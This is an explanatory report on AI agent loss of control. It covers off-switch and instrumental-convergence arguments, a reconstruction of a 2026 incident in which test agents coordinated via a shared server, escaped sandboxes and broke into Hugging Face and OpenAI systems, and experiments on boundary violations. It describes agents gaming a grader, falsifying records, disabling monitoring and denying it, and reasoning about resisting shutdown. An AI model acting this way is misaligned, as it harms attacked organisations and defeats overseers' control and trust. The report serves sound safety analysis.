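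Later guidance deals more directly with agents. In May 2026 CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advised organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). That advice was written for ordinary IT, but giving an agent unrestricted control of a water plant's pumps would clearly breach it. For OT in defence and national security, the US National Security Agency (NSA) has since recommended continuous checks on every user, device and communication, on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the agency cited attackers' use of AI as a growing risk. In October 2026 CISA, the NSA and the US standards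 institute NIST published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

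## Why might a capable agent resist being stopped, and why do some experts doubt it?

In a 1951 radio lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote the lecture and ask whether a machine would let people switch it off. The programs in the Boeing and Knight Capital accidents had no way to prevent a shutdown, but an agent that looks for another login when one fails might also look for a way around a stop command.

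The case for expecting this has five steps:

1. Training produces agents that work towards outcomes over long tasks.
2. Most outcomes are easier to reach with access, resources and continued operation.
3. Training does not reliably teach agents to give way when people want to stop them.
4. Agents become capable enough to get around the people and safeguards in their way.
5. People give them the access they need to do it.

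An agent that fits this description could resist a stop command for the same reason it works around a broken link, since both get in the way of its task. Sceptics dispute different steps in this argument, and some accept a step that others reject.

### Does software have goals?

A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that it picks moves by their expected effect on the result. The argument that a capable agent might resist being stopped only requires goals in this sense.

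Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a debate in which one objection is that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. The objection comes from a 2015 interview with Facebook's "artificial intelligence expert", a position Yann LeCun then held. On this view, evolution made animals fear death, but engineers don't have to build that fear into machines.

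The philosopher Gallow raises two doubts in *Instrumental Divergence*. First, today's software does many jobs without wanting anything, except in a loose sense, so smarter software might too. Second, a system trained for a job seems more likely to end up with the goal of doing that job than with one of the countless stranger goals it could have. Gallow calls both concerns fair but sets them aside to test the rest of the argument.

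In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) expects commercial pressure to produce such agents. Many valuable tasks involve planning, and a system that plans with an accurate picture of the world should do them better. He puts the chance of strong incentives to build these systems at 80 per cent, assuming they become feasible. The other 20 per cent allows for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised programs could do the work instead.

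Companies now sell agents for long tasks, which supports Carlsmith on this point. It is less clear how long an agent's goals last. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes language agents that get their objective from a user's request. Such a goal may disappear when the session ends. An agent with a goal like this would be unlikely to sustain a conspiracy for years, but it could still resist a stop command halfway through its task.

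### From almost any goal to staying switched on

Even a robot entirely indifferent to its own existence would have to avoid shutdown if shutdown would keep it from finishing its job. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and it is the standard answer to the claim that engineers can leave self-preservation out. Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, makes the same point in a line that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

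The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His instrumental convergence thesis, as Gallow summarises it, is that an agent with almost any final goal would do better if it survived, kept its goals unchanged, improved its own thinking, developed technology and acquired resources. Bostrom combined this with what he called the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very clever system need not be a decent one. He suggested, with some hedging, that the two theses together make catastrophe the "default outcome" of building a machine far more intelligent than people.

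Gallow thinks Bostrom conflates the claim that something would be useful to an agent with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with most of his plans, but he won't try to get it, because he values the time more and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way.

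To test the thesis, Gallow supposes that chance picks an agent's desires from all possible desires, and then works out which choices those desires favour. He finds that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or leave more options open later. He finds no leaning towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such. The leanings he does find are weak. If there are ten options, a leaning means only that the agent has a better than one-in-ten chance of choosing the favoured one. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute one of these leanings too, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

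Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent might not do everything it could to gain power, even if power would be useful to it. Money is useful to nearly everyone, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. For humanity to lose control permanently in the way Bostrom fears, agents would have to value power so highly, and people so little, that they would accept everyone's disempowerment to get it. Thorstad finds no argument that shows this is likely.

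He spends most of his effort on a set of mathematical results that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They measured how much power a situation gives an agent by averaging over many possible goals:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward obtainable from that state − reward for the state itself)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. The shutdown state has only one option, staying shut down.

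In a simplified case, a patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places to settle. If three different rewards are randomly assigned to the three outcomes, shutdown has the best one a third of the time. With 99 places to settle, that falls to one time in 100. By this count, an agent with random goals will usually avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment about a room called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as count sheep. If Dreamland has enough different states, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there and stay, which would give engineers an easy way to make agents safe. If instead a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, then the number of states does not predict what agents will do, and so does not support the worry about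 shutdown either.

He also denies that an agent's values are set at random. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the fact that harmful options outnumber kind ones does not make the helper more dangerous. Training is likewise supposed to select some values over others, even if imperfectly.

Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles between results, and proves that on several versions of this definition an agent with random goals leans towards more power. But many situations cannot be ranked this way. An agent content with most outcomes wants the power to rule out a few disasters, while one that dislikes most outcomes wants the power to secure a rare good one. Nobody can predict which situation an agent would prefer without knowing which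 kind it is.

The exception is a chance at near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any result. Tarsney argues that most agents of the kind he models would find this tempting, unless they already expected to do very well without it or to lose a lot by trying. The argument predicts much less in a world of many rivals where nobody can dominate. It also assumes that agents always maximise their expected score, which real language models may not do. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider case for catastrophe deserves.

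These objections most weaken the case for strict loss of control, in which serious harm cannot practically be ended. Thorstad accepts that agents might sometimes seek some power, as people do. Even that limited power-seeking could lead an agent to disable a monitoring program to finish a report on time.

### When would an agent leave the switch alone?

An agent with a reason to keep running may also have a reason to accept being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this in a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but does not know exactly what that is. It can take an action immediately without the human's approval, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

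Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 0.9 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.1 chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. The table shows how much each possibility contributes to the average.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.9) | If the action is bad (0.1) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
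| Wait for a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait for a human who errs at rate e | 10 × (1 − e) | −20 × e | 9 − 11e |

If the human never errs, waiting is worth 2 more than acting at once, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

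Whether the robot should wait for the human depends on how often the human makes mistakes. In this example, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the human's error rate, and acting at once is worth 7, so waiting is better only when e is below about 0.18. If the human gets one decision in four wrong, waiting is worth 6.25, and the robot does better for the human by ignoring the switch.

The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it thinks the action has a 0.99 chance of being good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it stops deferring once the human errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good stops deferring if the human makes any errors at all.

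Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is better able to judge what it should do. A sufficiently confident system could likewise judge its adult operators unfit to switch it off, which is a problem for anyone who hopes for obedient machines.

For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, the paper gives a formula for the incentive to wait:

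incentive to wait = (variance of the robot's estimate × how closely the human's permission follows the action's real value) − (size of the expected value × chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

An agent has more incentive to let a person switch it off when it is less sure what that person wants, as long as the person's decisions respond to what is actually at stake. Designers could therefore make an agent less certain, but one that is too unsure of what people want is not much use to them. It loses more of its usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, as an agent with a browser and a code runner usually does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a robot that learns a person's preferences from signals. When the person is imperfectly rational, the robot must still be uncertain about those preferences if it is to leave the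 switch alone.

The game covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only way to learn more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, look for the answer elsewhere and then decide. More importantly, the robot in the game already wants what is good for the human. An agent that is trying to maximise a test score may have no use for the human's opinion of the action, and the proof does not show that such an agent would let itself be switched off. Language models are not known to make this kind of calculation before they act, so the result is more useful as advice to designers than as a forecast.

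### Persistence without a wish to survive

Agents may also resist being stopped because training rewarded them for persisting. In one common method, developers have a model attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model to make the behavior that led to high scores more likely.

Suppose developers score a coding agent on whether its program passes a set of tests. Attempts that end at a failed login score 0, and attempts that find another way in and pass the tests score 1. After thousands of rounds, the agent has learned to get around obstacles. Nobody rewarded it for staying switched on, but if its training included no examples of stopping on request, it may treat a stop command much like a failed login, as an obstacle to get around.

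Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, can cause similar trouble. Thorstad describes a program whose score depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. Another program, meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, was scored on the height of the top of the red brick. It learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible score. An agent that had practised opening chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake, and in an environment full of keys it ignored the chests.

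Thorstad thinks we can learn little about advanced agents from these cases. Many involve very simple systems, and language models have a good grasp of human morality. In Russell's thought experiment, people order a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can test treatments. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same aim and asked whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

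That is fairly weak evidence because it shows that the model could give the right answer when asked, but not that an agent would act on it while trying to earn a score in the middle of a task. For similar reasons, Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to test for deception by watching what models do instead of relying on their self-reports.

Using studies of models available up to mid-2025, Uuk and colleagues also rate the evidence for reward hacking itself as "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence's quality, not a probability. In two independent studies, models went from simple cheating to tampering directly with their own reward, and standard remedies did not eliminate the behaviour. It was uncommon, though, and nobody has confirmed that it arises under natural conditions.

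A year later, OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as a by-product of its models' attempts to solve a security test, according to the Hindustan Times. Russell gives a similar explanation, and neither explanation depends on the agents fearing shutdown.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that the obvious remedy, penalising an agent whenever it takes access it should not have, could reward it for doing so discreetly. Suppose an agent switches off a log in ten practice runs because the work then goes faster. Reviewers notice this in six runs and mark them down, but give the other four full marks. The training has discouraged the agent from switching off logs, but has also rewarded it for not getting caught.

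If resistance is a habit learned in training, it should be strongest in situations that resemble that training, and developers should be able to reduce it by rewarding agents for stopping. If it comes from reasoning about goals, it should appear wherever an agent understands that being stopped would interfere with its plans, and better reasoning could make it worse. The habit is probably easier to fix, but it requires much less intelligence, so it could cause trouble sooner.

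### Capability, power and access

An agent that has a goal of continuing to run must also be able to do so. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to the common picture of AI as "a separate species". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming rivals to the people who used them. They mean "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat AI.

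Much of their case depends on separating capability from power. A model might be capable of writing an excellent plan for taking over an electricity grid, but it has no power over the grid without a connection to it or someone willing to carry out the plan. According to one summary, *AI as Normal Technology* argues that humans owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence, and that the usual idea of superintelligence fails once capability and power are separated.

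The same summary lists many ways to control AI besides giving it good values, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the permissions it needs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply, describes the essay as a scenario that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome. In that scenario, people and organisations keep control, and controlling AI becomes a growing share of people's work.

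Carlsmith had already considered part of this objection. He agrees that humans dominate the planet as groups with technology, and that a person alone and without education might fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, but he argues that AI systems could also form groups, use tools and invent new ones. He is cautious about the popular argument that people should fear cleverer machines because cleverer humans now decide the fate of chimpanzees. One reason is that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never decided the fate of mice. Another is that people will have considerable influence over how AI systems turn out, which chimpanzees never had over humans.

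The gap between capability and power will last only if people maintain it. An agent with no access is safe but not very useful, so companies always have a reason to grant a little more access. PocketOS did not know how much its access token allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore depends partly on whether people follow their advice. They are developing their position in a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

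Carlsmith also expects people to push back as failures become more serious. They may recall products, pass laws or agree on bans. He notes that some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and that societies have avoided human cloning. But he sees several ways this response could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from the early failures. Safer systems might cost more or do less, so careful companies would fall behind. Or a system with harmful goals might behave well for a long time because misbehaving was not yet worth the risk.

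### How likely do experts think it is?

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in his version of the argument for the period to 2070. Each estimate assumes that all the earlier steps have come true. The last column multiplies these probabilities together.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems become feasible | 65% | 65% |
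| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways, with over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

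The fourth and fifth rows correspond roughly to bounded and strict loss of control. Carlsmith estimated about a 14 per cent chance that AI systems seeking power would cause a trillion dollars' worth of damage, but he thought people would avoid permanent disempowerment in most such cases.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. Raising either of the 40 per cent figures to 80 per cent would alone produce a change of that size.

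Carlsmith warns readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for every step, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. Splitting an argument into more steps can lower the result, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Catastrophe could also happen without all six steps being true. He adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which may have affected his judgement.

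Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has given a more alarming figure. The Hindustan Times quotes his reply on X to a colleague who had resigned, in which he wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He believes Anthropic is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Carlsmith's revised figure is similar, but it covers the period until 2070 and includes permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

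Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, goes much further. Gallow quotes him as saying that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions is that everyone on Earth will die. Thorstad lists Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, among the researchers who have expressed significant concern about existential risk. At a conference in November 2026, Russell asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

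Thorstad thinks the argument from power-seeking is too weak to justify the attention governments now give it. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence offers weak support at best for expecting catastrophe by default. He also thinks the dangers are hard to identify "from the armchair" and will take careful empirical work to understand.

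## What happened when AI agents exceeded their limits in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's staff didn't connect the break-in to their agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

Two detailed accounts appeared in August, a technical report from OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

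### A test, a shared server and a message board

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and measures whether the agent can use that flaw to break in. As proof, the agent submits a secret string called a flag. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It relied on sandboxes, closed environments with no direct internet connection, to contain the models.

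The agents could still reach a shared server that supplied software packages, and OpenAI had given many of them the same login. According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file there on 20 April. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the server, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which needed a different file, deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a software flaw and information from the board to reach the internet.

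A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. Staff removed the shared login from new work and rebuilt the server, which erased the board. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again and had found a new way to leave notes. These were new agents, but the research model behind most of them had been in training while the earlier board existed, and erasing the board did not remove what the model had learned from it.

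### From a test score to another company's servers

The main board began when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. According to METR's reconstruction, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

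Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they assumed in their reasoning text that a grader would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader, which OpenAI was not using.

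The agents divided up the work. One long-running agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents reserved shared resources with words such as HOLD and VETO. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. But the coordination was often poor. One agent announced a high-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, heard nothing and went ahead.

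Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, all from small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering records concerned the automated grader, not people.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face logins that users had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain internal passwords, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from the first server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

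Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. This caused the largest drop in the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but nobody has identified it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and each agent could have several motives. In their reasoning, 97 agents showed interest in how the grader worked, 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. OpenAI gives a simpler account, in which the agents were looking for solutions online, but both accounts describe reward hacking.

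Impossible tasks seem to have set much of this off. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. The difference per task is large:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. This may be partly because agents that are stuck keep working after successful ones have stopped, so they have more time to use the board. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join it.

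ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be done with the intended flaw. Only 22 per cent have never been solved by any model, so if the estimate is right, models have passed at least 70 or so tasks without using that flaw.

Training had already rewarded agents for exceeding their limits. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed off-limits systems more over the course of one of the training runs that produced the research model. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents increased too. This supports the view that agents learn persistence as a habit.

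The agents understood their instructions, which told them to use only the intended flaw. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person to get in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human in their reasoning, and none of them went on to do it.

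GPT-4o's principled refusal in Thorstad's experiment looks less reassuring given that these agents could also produce the right moral reasons during the task, and most of them still carried on.

### The signals that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | Testing and training continued |
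| 27 June | An alert led to agents using the server as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over the server as administrators | Took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
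| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test, found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the agents continue looks worst in hindsight. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that staff took the activity for part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). That would be an easy mistake, because the test was supposed to make agents hack things. Unlike staff at Knight Capital, who had not read the warning e-mails, OpenAI's staff read the alert and traced it to its source before letting the agents continue, so most of the delay came from that decision rather than from detection. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance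 of the message board at the time of the July rebuild.

The alert that finally led to a shutdown concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face. On 19 July agents had broken out into that infrastructure and gained administrator access to part of it. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In a separate run that day, agents based on another model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator access again.

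On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, but six days later they found another version still running, with little traffic.

OpenAI estimates that the monitor it now runs on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they then have another 30 to establish a false alarm or pause the work. That hour is short compared with the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face. But OpenAI made its estimate after studying the incident closely, and an alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

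### How much the outside investigation can support

The three METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the spring events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise.

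METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It admits it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings.

A bigger weakness is that nobody could read all the material. The investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have caught a lie.

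The message counts are therefore more reliable than the percentages about motives. The counts come from a copy of the server's contents, and the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. However, the copy was made on 20 July, after agents had gained the access needed to change those contents. METR thinks they probably did not change them.

The California complaint gives somewhat different figures. It alleges 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 16 July, while OpenAI's report gives the dates as 11 to 13 July. The complaint also alleges that the platform's security team needed two weeks to repair the damage. No court had tested these claims when The Vanguard USA published *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

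### Where the incident falls on the scale

Judged by harm, the Hugging Face break-in was a deviation. It caused a company weeks of work and exposed private data, but nobody has reported damage anywhere near the threshold for a bounded loss of control. Containment is harder to judge. Hugging Face cut the agents off, but OpenAI, which was responsible for them, did not know what they were doing, so its control had failed on the operational test.

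The attack was probably not a runaway, because OpenAI was not trying to stop it at the time. What happened after the server was rebuilt on 5 and 6 July was closer to one. Staff had tried to close the agents' routes, but new agents were back on the internet within about two days of the rebuilt server going online.

The attack on OpenAI's own systems was also a deviation, judged by its known harm, but it was more worrying because the agents had reached credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that people would need to notice them. The tool still worked and raised the alarm, and staff ended the episode by stopping the tests and rebuilding the affected machines. Stuart Russell has described it as OpenAI losing control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to the Hindustan Times.

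### Other laboratories and later cases

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied to the lawsuit that "every major AI lab" had identified the same problem, The Vanguard USA reports. Axios's reporting gives this some support. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. These were also deviations, and the weak point was again the containment of the tests.

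The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, a rate that applies only to those tests. Few other disclosures give the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Without both, readers can't work out a rate, because a developer that reports ten incidents may have run a hundred agents or ten million.

The company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

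OpenAI made a series of further disclosures in the autumn:

- In early September it emerged that its agents had taken over a German wiki forum. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, accuses the company of having kept this quiet.
- In mid-September the company disclosed six incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, as Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes.
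- Later that month it disclosed that agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).
- In October it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.
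- Also in October, it reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds the hacking of an Australian government website to the admissions that followed the summer. Infobae reports that the California complaint counts at least 80 losses of control, of which OpenAI had made only 27 public. That total depends heavily on what counts as a loss of control, and a blocked attempt should not count equally with a successful break-in.

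These disclosures contain no evidence of anything more than a deviation. But where the company took months to discover an incident, it is more accurate to say that control was unverified during those months. The agents that weakened their own monitoring present a similar problem, because evidence of harm may have been lost.

The incident disclosed on 18 November was one of the milder ones. After its working memory was reset, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them and sent nothing, so it caused no harm. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as tentatively suggesting that the behaviour may stem from training meant to help models resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the text an agent reads). If so, training intended as a safety measure led to a new kind of unsafe behaviour.

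### Did the agents go "rogue"?

Fortune and ITPro call these agents "rogue", while OpenAI prefers the term "misalignment". Bonta describes a loss of control and calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety.

Accounts of the incident differ on where the blame lies. OpenAI presents it as a warning to the whole industry. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and expects criminals to build such groups on purpose. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, also regards it as a warning shot. Cathy O'Neil and Rumman Chowdhury, both longtime critics of how companies use algorithms, instead see failures of design and responsibility, as does the technology site Techdirt.

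A good deal of evidence supports the critics. OpenAI gave its agents a shared login, impossible tasks and a model trained not to give up. It switched off the product safeguards, rewarded cheating in training without noticing, and kept going after an alert. In the company's early experiments, the instructions and software it uses in products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. Because ordinary precautions reduced the danger so much, it was not an unavoidable result of building capable agents.

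Still, bad management does not fully explain what happened. Nobody designed the message board or told the agents to attack anyone, and what they did was against their instructions. They were "rogue" only in the sense that they recognised a limit and ignored it. They had not turned against OpenAI, and were still trying to pass its test.

The practical disagreement is over whether better engineering will be enough as agents improve. The 100-fold reduction in how often agents misbehave is encouraging, but when agents share what they find, one agent's discovery can lead many others to misbehave. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and hundreds of other agents followed.

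## What have controlled experiments shown, and how far can they be trusted?

The Hugging Face break-in involved a shared login, impossible tasks and a model trained to persist, so we can't tell from it how much each one mattered. Experimenters can change one condition at a time. But they have to invent the situation, and an agent may behave differently in an invented office than in a real one.

### A missing rule and a forbidden tool

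Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested when an agent doing legitimate work will overstep its authority. The researchers, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, used a simulated workplace with no attacker and always left the agents an authorised way to proceed. They varied three conditions:

- Goal pressure: the instructions either added urgency, such as an approaching release deadline, or did not.
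- Constraints: the agent either kept its full instructions or, partway through, received a summary that left out what it must not do.
- Opportunity: a tool for a forbidden action either became available or did not.

The summaries imitate how agent software routinely shortens the history of a long task to fit the model's limit on text. Such a summary usually keeps the goal and the progress so far but can easily omit a prohibition.

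Five models each did six kinds of task under all eight combinations, repeating each task five times per combination, for 1,200 runs in total. A run counted as loss of control if the agent took an unauthorised action that had an effect in the simulated workplace. This definition is broad because it covers any boundary violation, even if people could have stopped the agent. Each row of the table covers 300 runs.

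| Prohibitions | Forbidden tool | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Not available | 0% |
| Left out | Not available | 0% |
| Kept | Available | 9.3% |
| Left out | Available | 55% |

Ying and colleagues report that the violation rate rose from 0 to 55 per cent when a constraint was weakened and the unsafe action was available. The zeros are weak evidence, because an agent without the forbidden tool could not commit the violation. The fairer comparison is between 9.3 and 55 per cent, since the tool was available in both cases, and this is still nearly a sixfold increase.

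Goal pressure mattered much less. When the agents had the tool but not the prohibitions, urgency raised the violation rate from 49 to 61 per cent. With 150 runs in each condition, that difference is barely statistically significant, and one of the five models broke the rules slightly less often under pressure. No runs without the tool ended in a violation, so restricting an agent's permissions should prevent more violations than relaxing its deadlines.

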